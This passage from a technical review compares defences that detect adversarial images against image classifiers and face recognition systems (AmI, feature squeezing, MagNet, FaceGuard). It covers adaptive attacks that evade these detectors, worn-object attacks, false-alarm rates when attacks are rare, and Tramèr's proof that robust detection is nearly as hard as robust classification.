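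The most direct test of a transformation detector on faces uses class probabilities. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) ran feature squeezing on VGG-Face, a network that classifies faces into a fixed list of people. They made 100 adversarial images for each untargeted attack, and 100 for each of two target identities for each targeted attack. Besides the familiar attacks, they included a square patch and patterned glasses, both added digitally.

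The table gives the percentage of images flagged by feature squeezing and by AmI, the detector that Tao and colleagues proposed. Where there are two figures, each is for one of the two targets.

| Images | Feature squeezing | AmI |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 77, 71 | 97, 98 |
| Glasses | 73, 58 | 85, 85 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 68, 65 | 91, 95 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 60, 50 | 99, 99 |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 42, 37 | 97, 100 |
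| FGSM | 36 | 91 |
| BIM | 20 | 90 |
| Normal faces, VGG Face dataset | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| Normal faces, CelebA | 28.4 | 9.0 |

Feature squeezing detected 55% of the attacks on average, but it also flagged nearly a quarter of normal faces. It flagged BIM images no more often than normal ones. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it had detected at least 97% of L∞ Carlini-Wagner images with far fewer false alarms.

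Tao and colleagues suspect that squeezing removes simple features such as colour depth, while face recognition relies on more abstract ones, and that recognising normal faces also depends on the removed features. The second point fits the false alarms, since telling many similar faces apart may well require detail that recognising a panda does not. The missed attacks are harder to interpret because Tao and colleagues don't report which squeezers or threshold they used. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but could only have lowered the detection rates further.

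As with ordinary photographs, the two untargeted attacks, FGSM and BIM, had the lowest detection rates. If untargeted attacks really are harder to detect, that matters more for face recognition, where attackers usually want to evade recognition.

### AmI changes the network instead of the image

AmI also compares two outputs, but it leaves the image alone and runs it through an altered copy of the network. The idea is that a correct answer should rest on features a person would recognise, such as the eyes or nose. AmI looks for the neurons that respond to each of these features and builds the copy around them:

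1. Replace the nose in a photograph with other people's noses, and list the neurons in each layer whose activity changes more than the layer's median change.
2. Paste the original nose into other people's faces, and list the neurons whose activity changes by no more than the median.
3. Keep the neurons on both lists as "witnesses" of the nose. Do the same for the mouth and each eye.
4. Build a copy of the network that strengthens the witnesses and weakens other highly active neurons.
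5. Flag an image if the original network and the copy name different people.

The search needed only ten photographs and found fewer than 20 witnesses per feature in any layer, out of 64 to 4,096 neurons. To strengthen a witness with activity v, AmI replaces v with

v′ = (ε + 1 − exp(−(v − min)/(βσ))) · v

Here σ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' activity in that layer. The paper sets ε to 1.15 and β to 60. A smaller β strengthens the witnesses more. For a neuron ten standard deviations above the minimum, the multiplier is about 1.30 when β is 60 and 1.86 when β is 8.

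Most of AmI's detection comes from weakening the non-witness neurons rather than strengthening the witnesses. Weakening alone detected 71% to 97% of the patch and glasses attacks, while strengthening alone detected only 8% to 19%. Tao and colleagues also removed the witnesses of one feature at a time and called AmI robust because detection rates fell only slightly. However, the false positive rate rose from 9.9% to between 18% and 27%.

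In *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini (2019) concluded that it is not. The attack used only the original network, changed no pixel by more than 0.01, and tried to make the network choose a random wrong identity with high confidence. If AmI's altered copy of the network disagreed, the attack started again with a new random target. It eventually succeeded every time, after a median of 25 attempts. By this measure, AmI's detection rate is 0%, lower than its 9.9% false positive rate on normal faces.

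The two sets of results are more compatible than they look. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean that AmI rejected about 97% of them, close to the rates Tao and colleagues published. Carlini counts an attack as successful if any attempt gets through. This is the right measure for an attacker who has a copy of the system and can test attempts privately, discarding the failures. An attacker who had to submit every attempt would typically be detected about two dozen times before succeeding. Carlini expected that an attack designed to evade AmI would need much less effort, but did not build one.

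The attack could end at any wrong identity. It therefore doesn't establish how easily somebody could impersonate a chosen person.

*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (Ma, Ye and Mehnaz, 2023) failed to reproduce AmI's published rates with its published settings, and matched them only by choosing a different β for almost every attack.

| Attack | Published rate | Rate with β = 60 | β that gives the published rate |
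|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, two targets | 97%, 98% | 19%, 40% | 8, 8 |
| Glasses, two targets | 85%, 85% | 36%, 44% | 19, 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

An operator can't tune β to an unknown attack. The results also varied with the operating system and the software library, which is a bad sign for a detector that depends on small differences between two networks.

Ma and colleagues nevertheless defend AmI against Carlini. Using his code, they reproduced the 0% detection rate with β at 60, then reported that AmI caught all the same images with β at 5. They give no false positive rate for that setting. Since a smaller β changes the network more, it may also change the network's answer on many normal faces. They also did not rerun the attack against the new setting, so an attacker who kept trying might succeed again.

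They also object that Carlini considered only images on which both networks make the same mistake, but this objection is weak because an attacker would choose exactly those images. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) follows AmI in comparing predictions before and after adjusting neurons.

### Filters on damaged and attacked faces

Other face studies use filters without comparing similarities. Goswami, Ratha and colleagues damaged half of the faces in two databases, PaSC and MEDS, in *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018). They drew thin black lines across the image, flipped the most significant bits of random pixels, or blacked out the eyes, the forehead or the beard area. Nobody optimised these changes against a network, and they are easy to see, but they still made recognition much worse.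 At a false accept rate of 1%, the black lines reduced the share of same-person pairs that VGG-Face accepted on PaSC from 54.3% to 3.2%.

Goswami and colleagues detect such images from the activity of the network's hidden layers. They calculate how far each layer's response is from its average over 40,000 normal faces, and a trained classifier uses these distances to classify the image. For comparison, they tested the adaptive filter of Liang and colleagues, whose strength depends on the image's entropy. The table gives the accuracy in per cent on equal numbers of damaged and normal faces, so guessing would score 50%.

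| Damage | Adaptive filter, MEDS | Hidden layers, MEDS | Adaptive filter, PaSC | Hidden layers, PaSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beard area | 81.2 | 86.8 | 83.4 | 99.8 |
| Eyes | 80.4 | 86.0 | 84.9 | 99.7 |
| Forehead | 79.8 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 99.8 |
| Black lines | 62.1 | 84.4 | 85.1 | 99.9 |
| Flipped bits | 80.2 | 85.4 | 88.2 | 99.8 |

The filter did better than one might expect on blacked-out regions, which mild smoothing cannot restore, possibly because the network had low confidence on these faces and any small change altered its output. Both detectors also trained on the five kinds of damage used in the test, which may have helped them. The hidden-layer detector raised false alarms on faces in very bright or dim light.

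To repair flagged images, the paper applied a 5 × 5 median filter and switched off the network's most noise-sensitive filters. On MEDS, the damage had lowered VGG-Face's acceptance of same-person pairs from 78.4% to 30.5%, and the repair raised it to 40.6%. Across two networks and both databases, the repair recovered between a fifth and two fifths of the loss. The paper doesn't separate the effect of the median filter from that of the network changes. It also tested DeepFool and a single perturbation designed to work on many images, but no attack that took the detector or the repair into account.

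*SmartBox* (2018) is a software toolbox for comparing detectors and repairs on faces. Its adversarial images were made by applying attacks, including DeepFool, gradient methods and the elastic-net attack, to images from the Extended Yale Face Database B. Deb and colleagues later used the toolbox's filter-based detector as a baseline, and their description suggests that the detector is a version of the same entropy-based filter.

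In *Image Transformation-Based Defense Against Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Learning Models*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2021) apply a wavelet transform and a sine transform, which separate coarse structure in an image from fine detail. They then train a classifier to detect adversarial images from the resulting numbers, without using the recognition network's output. On ImageNet photographs and MBGC faces, the detector was at least 84.2% accurate on databases it had trained on and at least 80.1% accurate on new ones.

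Agarwal and colleagues argue that such a detector is strong partly because an attacker can't differentiate it. The transforms themselves probably don't prevent this, because both are linear and gradients pass through them. Any obstacle would have to come from another part of the system. The researchers' tests on unfamiliar databases and attacks measure generalisation rather than resistance to an attacker who knows the detector.

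Deb and colleagues tested all three approaches on 9,164 normal faces from LFW and the same number of adversarial faces from each of six attacks. Three of the attacks are specific to faces. AdvFaces uses a trained network to alter the eyes, nose and mouth, GFLM warps the shape of the face, and SemanticAdv edits facial attributes. The table again gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50%.

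| Detector | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | AdvFaces | GFLM | SemanticAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter from SmartBox | 58.8 | 62.5 | 51.3 | 54.9 | 51.0 | 62.1 |
| Hidden layers (2019 version) | 84.6 | 91.3 | 89.8 | 76.5 | 53.0 | 81.1 |
| Wavelet and sine transforms | 94.4 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 74.3 | 51.7 | 87.0 |
| FaceGuard | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |

The filter performed close to chance on every attack, so its accuracy on visible damage in the 2018 study poorly predicts how it handles fine perturbations. The three older detectors all failed on GFLM, which moves parts of the face instead of adding noise. The paper reports an average of 87.0% for the wavelet and sine detector, but the six figures average 82.3%.

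### FaceGuard, and MagNet on faces

Deb and colleagues' system, FaceGuard, trains three networks together. A generator alters normal faces so that a recognition network no longer matches them with the originals, and a penalty on repetition makes it vary the alterations. A detector learns to tell the altered faces from normal ones. A purifier learns to estimate the alteration and subtract it. In use, the purifier processes only the faces that the detector flags.

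Although the training data contained no images from the six test attacks, the detector wrongly flagged only 28 of 9,164 normal faces on LFW and missed 46 of 54,984 adversarial ones. Its average accuracy was 99.81% on LFW, 98.73% on CelebA and 99.35% on FFHQ, another face dataset. The generator learned to attack FaceNet, while the test attacks targeted ArcFace, so the detector did not need training on attacks against the recognition network it protected.

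These are static results, because no attack targeted FaceGuard itself. Two of the paper's training experiments give reason for caution. When the generator was also trained to fool the detector, the detector's accuracy on AdvFaces fell to 50%. This wasn't an attack on the finished system, but it shows that a generator trained against the detector can defeat it. When the detector was trained only on images from an already finished generator, its accuracy was 52%. Its success seems to depend heavily on the variety of alterations in its training images, and an attacker could try alterations outside that range.

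The same paper contains a rare test of MagNet on faces. Deb and colleagues retrained MagNet's autoencoder on about 494,000 face photographs and used it to clean images before ArcFace compared them. The table gives the percentage of same-person pairs that ArcFace accepted, at a false accept rate of 0.1%. The figures for attacked images are averages over the six attacks.

| Purifier | Normal pairs | Attacked pairs |
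|---|---|---|
| None | 99.82 | 34.27 |
| MagNet | 94.47 | 38.32 |
| DefenseGAN (rebuilds the face with a generative network) | 96.78 | 39.21 |
| Feature Distillation (JPEG compression) | 94.64 | 41.77 |
| A-VAE (variational autoencoder) | 93.71 | 51.99 |
| NRP (autoencoder) | 97.54 | 61.44 |
| FaceGuard | 99.81 | 77.46 |

MagNet raised acceptance of attacked pairs by 4.1 points but lowered acceptance of normal pairs by 5.4, so it would reduce wrongful rejections only if more than 57% of the faces were adversarial. JPEG compression had much the same problem. FaceGuard has an advantage on normal faces in this comparison because it leaves most of them unpurified, whereas the other purifiers process every face. The test also measures only MagNet's cleaning, so it doesn't show how often the reconstruction error or a change in similarity would have revealed an attack.

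None of Tao et al., Goswami et al. or Deb et al. tested foveation or a scaling detector on faces. The closest is a step in AmI that, in some layers, crops a 28 × 28 grid of activity to its middle 24 × 24 and stretches that back to full size. AmI does this only to the neurons it is weakening, and the AmI paper doesn't measure the step separately.

Cropping may also work less well on faces than on ImageNet. Deb and colleagues, for example, locate the eyes, nose and mouth in each photograph, then align and resize it before recognition. Aligning the face would largely cancel any earlier shift or rescaling by the defender. Shifting the face after alignment would put it in a position that was rare in the network's training data, which could cause more false alarms.

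### Printed glasses and other worn objects

The attacks described so far alter a digital file, so the attacker needs a way to submit one, such as an identity check that accepts uploaded photographs. At a gate with its own camera, an attacker can change only what the camera sees. Sharif and colleagues showed in 2016 that patterned eyeglass frames can make a system mistake the wearer for someone else or fail to recognise them. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) also lists AdvHat, a pattern worn on a hat, and patches for the face. *FACESEC*, which presents a framework for testing face recognition, criticises earlier evaluations for concentrating on one kind of attack, because a system's robustness can differ between kinds.

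Smoothing works better on faint digital noise than on glasses frames because the noise varies from pixel to pixel. If an attacker shifts pixels up and down by 0.03 in a checkerboard pattern, averaging over a 3 × 3 window shrinks the shift to about 0.003. If the attacker instead wears frames that appear 12 pixels thick and differ from the skin by 0.6, averaging leaves that difference unchanged in the middle of the frame, where all the neighbouring pixels belong to the frame too. A small median filter does no better. A filter wide enough to erase the frames would also erase the eyes.

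A worn pattern also has to work after the printer, the camera and small head movements have blurred, shifted or rescaled it. A pattern that fools the system in person has therefore still worked after changes much like those the defender would apply. Athalye and colleagues' printed turtle kept its wrong label from most viewpoints for the same reason.

In a review of denoising defences for faces, Gu (2025) similarly concludes that filtering and JPEG compression work against attacks that resemble noise but not against other kinds.

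The results of Tao and colleagues seem to contradict this, because feature squeezing caught 58% to 77% of their patch and glasses images but only 20% to 36% of those from FGSM and BIM. However, they added the glasses digitally instead of photographing people wearing them, and a digital pattern can rely on exact pixel values that even mild smoothing disturbs. The glasses and patch attacks were also targeted, unlike FGSM and BIM. The experiment therefore shows that squeezing can disrupt some large digital patterns, but it provides little evidence about printed ones.

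Worn objects also make false alarms harder to avoid, since many honest users wear glasses or hats. FaceGuard made few errors, but it accepted as normal some adversarial faces that were partly covered by objects such as hats.

### The 2025 face recognition challenge

Tremoço and colleagues organised a competition in 2025 with separate tracks for detecting adversarial faces and for recognising people despite the attacks. Entrants received normal and adversarial images from CelebA and LFW. The organisers made the adversarial images with ten attacks, including BIM, DeepFool, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner. They computed the attacks on a public ArcFace model and relied on them to fool other networks too, a property called transferability. This imitates an attacker who can't see inside the system.

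The hidden test set used good-quality photographs similar to those in visa applications. It contained 44,000 evasion images from four methods and 220,000 impersonation images from two. The evasion methods were black grid lines, flipped significant bits and two variants of FGSM, one of which the entrants had already seen. The grid lines and flipped bits closely resemble the damage that Goswami and colleagues used in 2018. They test whether a detector can handle unfamiliar corruption, but they are not designed to go unnoticed by a person or the detector.

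The organisers note that preprocessing and adversarial training often fail against unseen and adaptive attacks. Their hidden test includes three attacks that entrants had not seen. It includes no adaptive attacks, because every entry was tested on the same images and nobody attacked the submitted detectors directly.

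## The transformations under the same tests

Most of the results so far can't be used to rank the methods, because they come from different images, networks and attacks. A few studies have tested several methods side by side, mainly feature squeezing, MagNet and simple changes such as shifts and rotations. None of the studies below tested foveation or a diffusion denoiser.

### Squeezing and MagNet at equal false positive rates

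Detection rates are hard to compare unless the detectors raise false alarms equally often. Xu and colleagues therefore built MagNet's detectors from its published description, measured how often they flagged clean images, and adjusted the squeezing thresholds to match that rate. They then tested both methods on the attacks from the squeezing experiments. The table gives detection rates in per cent.

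| Dataset | False positive rate | Detector | All adversarial images | Successful ones only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.40 | Squeezing | 69.08 | 78.75 |
| MNIST | 0.40 | MagNet | 91.77 | 95.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28 | Squeezing | 60.87 | 61.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28 | MagNet | 50.36 | 50.46 |

MagNet does better than squeezing on digits but worse on colour photographs. Squeezing's headline rates count only successful adversarial images, so the last column is the right comparison. Squeezing detects far fewer attacks at stricter thresholds. On MNIST, cutting the false positive rate from 3.98% to 0.40% lowered detection from 98.15% to 78.75%. On CIFAR-10, cutting it from 4.93% to 1.28% lowered detection from 84.53% to 61.88%.

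*A Few Large Shifts* identifies dependence on a well-tuned threshold as a weakness of such detectors, and these results give an idea of how large that weakness is. The results are imprecise because the matched rates correspond to only about two false alarms among roughly 500 clean digits and about seven among roughly 550 clean colour images in the test half of the data.

### Eight detectors on four datasets

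Aldahdooh and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in their 2021 review, covering squeezing, MagNet and six detectors that don't transform the image. Three of the six learn from adversarial examples, and the other three examine the network's hidden layers using only clean training images. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes).

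All the attacks were untargeted and static. The white-box attacker knew the classifier, the black-box attacker had no access to its internals, and the grey-box attacker built a substitute from the same training data. The next table gives average detection rates and false positive rates as percentages.

| Dataset | Squeezing, white-box | MagNet, white-box | Squeezing, black-box | MagNet, black-box | Squeezing, false positives | MagNet, false positives |
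|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.6 | 78.7 | 94.4 | 68.6 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.9 | 10.1 | 47.9 | 24.5 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| SVHN | 35.1 | 40.4 | 75.1 | 23.7 | 5.1 | 0.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 28.6 | 1.2 | 27.8 | 22.8 | 5.3 | 0.9 |

These false positive rates differ, which puts MagNet at a disadvantage. It was set to flag 5% of clean images on the three colour datasets, but it flagged less than 1%. On SVHN, it still detected more white-box attacks than squeezing did, with about a tenth as many false positives.

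Aldahdooh and colleagues also tested MagNet using only its reconstruction error, without the reformer that corrects labels or the detectors that compare the classifier's outputs. This may be why MagNet detected 10% of white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 in their test but 50% in the test by Xu and colleagues, although the attacks also differed.

Squeezing also did much worse on CIFAR-10 than in its original test, at nearly the same false positive rate. The choice of attacks explains some of this, since ten of the 18 white-box settings were versions of BIM or PGD, and BIM had already been hard to detect. But squeezing also did worse against attacks used in both tests, catching 56% of the L∞ Carlini-Wagner images, compared with at least 98% originally, and 39% of the DeepFool images, compared with 77%. The original Carlini-Wagner attacks were targeted and the new ones were not, which supports the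 suspicion that untargeted attacks are harder to detect. DeepFool was untargeted both times, however, so the different networks must matter as well.

The results for individual attacks on CIFAR-10 are more informative than the averages. Budgets in the next table are in brightness steps out of 255, except for the L2 attack, which uses a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

| Images | Squeezing flagged | MagNet flagged |
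|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 budget 0.25 | 73.6% | 0.6% |
| PGD, L2 budget 0.5 | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| PGD, L∞ budget 8 | 8.2% | 0.6% |
| PGD, L∞ budget 16 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| FGSM, budget 16 | 35.3% | 3.1% |
| FGSM, budget 32 | 32.8% | 100% |
| HopSkipJump | 84.2% | 0.6% |
| Square attack | 17.8% | 94.0% |
| Rotation and shift | 22.5% | 2.3% |
| Clean images | 5.1% | 0.8% |

Squeezing becomes a worse detector as PGD gets stronger. At a budget of 16, it flagged 0.2% of the attacked images and 5.1% of the clean ones, so the attacked images were much more stable under squeezing. The attacker here knew nothing about the squeezers, which fits Sharma and Chen's finding that a stronger attack can evade them without being adapted to them.

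The reconstruction error, by contrast, catches large perturbations but flags faint ones no more often than clean images. The black-box attacks show the same contrast. HopSkipJump searches for an image near the boundary between two classes, where squeezing easily changes the label but the autoencoder's reconstruction error is small. The square attack adds coloured blocks to the image, which the autoencoder reproduces badly. A detector that combined both scores might therefore catch more attacks than either alone. The full MagNet does something close to this on CIFAR-10.

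Neither score helps much against an attacker who rotates and shifts the image. A rotated image contains no added noise to smooth away, and an autoencoder that works on small patches can reconstruct it well.

Squeezing's average detection rate for the grey-box attacks on CIFAR-10 was 44.5%, almost the same as for the white-box ones. Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute the small differences to how they calculated the threshold. But the rates for individual attacks changed a lot in both directions. Detection of PGD with an L∞ budget of 8 rose from 8.2% to 46.4% when the attacker used a substitute network, while detection of the weakest L1 version of PGD fell from 75.6% to 41.8%. A small change in threshold is unlikely to explain changes this large. The real classifier is probably less confident in its wrong answer when a stronger attack comes from a substitute, which makes the attack easier to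 undo.

NIC, a detector that checks each hidden layer for unusual activity, had the best white-box averages. It caught 99.8% of attacks on MNIST, 78.7% on CIFAR-10 and 85.7% on SVHN, with about 10% false positives. It also scored 100% in all 21 white-box and black-box settings on Tiny ImageNet. This perfect score is hard to believe given its 58.2% average against black-box attacks on CIFAR-10, and may come from a fault in the setup.

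### Why some transformations expose more attacks

Liu and colleagues compared the transformations using the same ImageNet photographs, Inception-v3 network and measure of inconsistency, KL divergence. They tested on 360 clean images and 120 images from each of three attacks. For each transformation, they chose the threshold that best separated clean from adversarial images in a training set. The table shows the percentage of images flagged for some of the settings.

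| Transformation | Carlini-Wagner L2 | FGSM | BIM | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by one pixel in each direction | 100 | 78 | 32 | 9 |
| Horizontal flip | 99 | 80 | 41 | 12 |
| Shrink to 80% and enlarge again | 100 | 73 | 22 | 11 |
| Gaussian blur | 100 | 68 | 56 | 18 |
| Median filter | 99 | 77 | 53 | 12 |
| 3 × 3 maximum filter | 96 | 71 | 88 | 21 |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 93 | 83 | 79 | 27 |
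| 4-bit colour | 100 | 41 | 9 | 33 |

Almost any transformation, even a one-pixel shift, exposes the Carlini-Wagner images, but BIM images require much harsher ones. The maximum filter, which replaces each pixel with the brightest one nearby, caught 88% of the BIM images but also flagged about one clean image in five. Choosing a transformation therefore partly means deciding how many false alarms to accept in order to catch the more stable attacks.

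Colour reduction does worst because it affects clean images more than some attacked ones. Reducing colour to 4 bits gave an average divergence of 0.062 on clean images and 0.014 on BIM images. The same reversal occurs with PGD in the review, and it may have the same cause, since Liu and colleagues gave FGSM and BIM a budget of 0.1. They call this low, but on a pixel scale of 0 to 1 it would be about 25 brightness steps out of 255.

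The combined detector, AdvJudge, had a ROC-AUC of 97%, compared with 90% for the best single transformation, the maximum filter, and 58% for the worst, 6-bit colour. The paper reports a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 92% and a detection rate of 94% for AdvJudge. It seems to have swapped the two measures, because most of its figures for single transformations match its other tables only if they are switched. Either way, AdvJudge would have flagged roughly 6% to 8% of clean images.

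To find out which transformations mattered, they used integrated gradients, a method that divides a network's output among its inputs. Flipping contributed most to classifying an image as adversarial, and colour reduction least. A large change under added noise counted as evidence that an image was clean. This is odd because noise changed the output for Carlini-Wagner images about eight times as much as for clean ones.

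Because of this, AdvJudge missed at least one adversarial image, a Carlini-Wagner example with a divergence of 2.94 under noise, more than ten times the threshold for noise alone. A rule that took the largest score, as feature squeezing does, might have caught it. AdvJudge probably learned this pattern from FGSM images, whose divergence under noise was no higher than that of clean images. Training on a different mix of attacks could give the transformations quite different weights.

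### Newer comparisons and running costs

More recent comparisons often come from papers that propose a rival detector. *KoALA (2025)* tested squeezing and MagNet on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 2/255. Squeezing did poorly against FGSM and Carlini-Wagner, and MagNet did poorly against PGD. The paper's own detector did well against all three attacks.

That paper counts an attacked image only if the detector did not flag the clean original. This is sensible, but it leaves out the images each detector falsely flags, so two detectors may be tested on different images.

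Computing time and storage are easier to compare than detection rates. Xu and colleagues note that squeezing can be slower in use than a trained detector because of its extra copies. Aldahdooh and colleagues rate squeezing as needing very little setup and no extra storage, with a moderate delay per image. They rate MagNet's training and storage needs as moderate and its delay as small, though the full system would take longer than the part they tested.

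They also rate NIC as the slowest of the eight detectors and cite a 28% increase in running time on one ImageNet network. Three squeezers require three more runs of the classifier, which quadruples the computation, although a graphics processor can process the copies together. The ratings are rough estimates on a three-level scale.

The next table lists the main methods. An asterisk marks a result that is not comparable with a detection rate. Even the unmarked results come from different tests.

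| Method | Change to the image | Training | Extra network runs per image | Tested on | Best static result | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foveation | Crop and enlarge | None for simple crops | 1 per crop | ImageNet | 83.1% top-5 accuracy after the crop* | Only against a different crop |
| Feature squeezing | Fewer colours, smoothing | None | 2 or 3 | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, faces | 98.15% detected, 3.98% false positives (MNIST) | Yes, on small images |
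| Blur ("scaling") | Gaussian blur | None | 1 | Street-scene segmentation | ROC-AUC of 100%* | Yes |
| Overlapping patches | Random squares | None | 100 for 50 pairs | Street-scene segmentation | ROC-AUC of 100%* | Yes |
| MagNet | Autoencoder | Clean images | 1 classifier run, plus the autoencoders | MNIST, CIFAR-10, faces | 100% flagged or corrected (MNIST, weak attacks)* | Yes |
| DiffPure | Add noise, then denoise | Clean images | About 100 denoiser runs on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | 89.6% accuracy after cleaning* | Yes |
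| AdvJudge | Nine transformations | Clean and adversarial images | 9 | ImageNet | ROC-AUC of 97%* | No |

For foveation and DiffPure, the run counts assume that a detector compares an image with its transformed copy, which the original papers did not do. Even so, DiffPure stands out for how much computation it needs. A hundred passes through a large denoiser for every image would probably be too slow for a busy service unless a faster test first picked out the suspicious ones.

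### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

The test sets above contain about as many adversarial images as clean ones. Xu and colleagues note that real traffic is mostly legitimate, and that a detector with many false alarms would be useless for many security tasks. Let r be the share of images that are adversarial, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is then

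rD / (rD + (1 − r)F)

On ImageNet, squeezing has a D of 85.94% and an F of 8.33%. If one image in 10,000 is adversarial, a million images include 100 adversarial ones, and the detector flags about 86 of them. It also flags 8.33% of the other 999,900, or about 83,000, so only about one flagged image in 970 is adversarial.

| Share adversarial | True alarms per million images | False alarms per million images | Alarms that are correct |
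|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 429,700 | 41,650 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,594 | 82,467 | 9.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 859 | 83,217 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 86 | 83,292 | 0.1% |

The same detector looks reliable in the first row and almost useless in the last. AdvJudge's precision of over 90% was also measured on a test set that was half adversarial, and would fall to around 0.1% under the conditions in the last row.

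A stricter threshold helps, but most alarms would still be false. At squeezing's rates from the matched CIFAR-10 test, a million images would produce about 62 true alarms and 12,800 false ones. For half the alarms to be correct at the original detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0086%, or one clean image in 11,600. The ImageNet test measured false alarms on roughly 450 clean images, too few to confirm such a rate. Even a detector that raised no false alarms would have to be tested on about 35,000 clean images to show with 95% confidence that its rate was that low.

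An image that squeezing flags is still about ten times as likely to be adversarial as an average image, which may justify a slower second check. If the operator can link images to a client, several alarms from the same client are stronger evidence than one. Out of 20 images, an honest client would trigger 1.7 alarms on average, while an attacker would trigger about 17 if every image fooled the classifier, or five if every attempt failed. This calculation treats each image as independent, but an honest client who keeps sending the same unusual kind of photograph could trigger alarms as often as an attacker.

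## Why detection cannot escape the problem of robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that withstands every perturbation up to a budget ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands every perturbation up to ε/2. Detection is therefore closer in difficulty to robust classification than it looks, even though a detector can refuse to answer instead of labelling an altered image correctly. The proof doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it applies to detectors that use crops, squeezers, autoencoders or diffusion denoisers.

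### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image x if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the same label or rejects the image. Rejecting x itself counts as an error, so a system that rejects everything is not robust.

The new classifier receives an image x̂, which an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2 from x:

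1. Run the system on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

If the system is robust on x, the search always succeeds, because x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. The search may find some other image x′ instead, but the triangle inequality limits how far x′ can be from x:

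d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The system must therefore either reject x′ or label it correctly. Since it accepted x′, the label is right.

Suppose ε is 8/255, so an attacker on the new classifier can change each pixel by up to 4 brightness steps. A pixel with a clean value of 100 arrives as 104, and the system rejects the image. The search then tries values within 4 steps of each pixel's received value. For this pixel, that means 100 to 108, which are all within 8 steps of the clean value. If the attacker could change pixels by 8 steps, the pixel might arrive as 108. A search wide enough to reach 100 would then also include values up to 116, where the system might accept a wrong label.

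Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender sends every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in each group of three but can correct only one.

A robust classifier also yields a detector. If the classifier is robust up to ε/2, the detector can reject any image for which the classifier gives a different label to some image within ε/2. To evade this detector, an attacker who moves x by up to ε needs every image within ε/2 of the result to have the same wrong label. But the midpoint between x and the result is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels it correctly and the detector rejects the result.

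This detector is an extreme form of prediction inconsistency that tries every small change to the image instead of one or a few. It is useful only if the classifier is already robust. For most clean photographs, some small change alters the label an ordinary network assigns, so the detector would reject them too.

### What published detectors would imply

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims for 14 detectors. For most of them, he had to estimate robust accuracy from separate error rates:

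robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on clean images)

For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 detector that missed at most 19% of attacks with an L2 budget of 4, at a false positive rate of 20%. Their classifier was wrong on 5% of clean images. By the theorem's formula, these results imply a classifier with at least 56% accuracy against attacks with a budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10%.

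The next table adds feature squeezing, the hidden-layer detector NIC, and detectors by Miller and colleagues and Roth and colleagues.

| Detector | Dataset | Budget ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
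| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one available. Not all of the gaps are large, and one is only 7% against 5%. The comparison uses classifiers from 2021 or earlier, so later progress may have narrowed some gaps.

None of the papers claimed such a breakthrough in classification. The figures were high mainly because, as Tramèr notes, most of the detectors had been tested only against static attacks. He treats those results as estimates of worst-case performance, but a paper that claims only to detect static attacks doesn't imply that the implausible classifier exists. The theorem is therefore a reason not to read such detection rates as robustness, though the rates themselves may be correct.

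### What the theorem leaves open

The classifier in the proof may be impossible to run in practice. At ε = 8/255, the search covers about nine values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, or roughly 10²⁹³¹ images. An optimisation method could avoid trying them all, but for a neural network it is not guaranteed to find an accepted image. A fast, robust detector could therefore exist even if nobody could build a fast, robust classifier.

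Tramèr argues that a strong detector would still be surprising, because the slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector does. He points to evidence that a shortage of data limits robust classification more than a shortage of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new ones. This argument is reasonable, but it is a judgement about current methods and not part of the proof.

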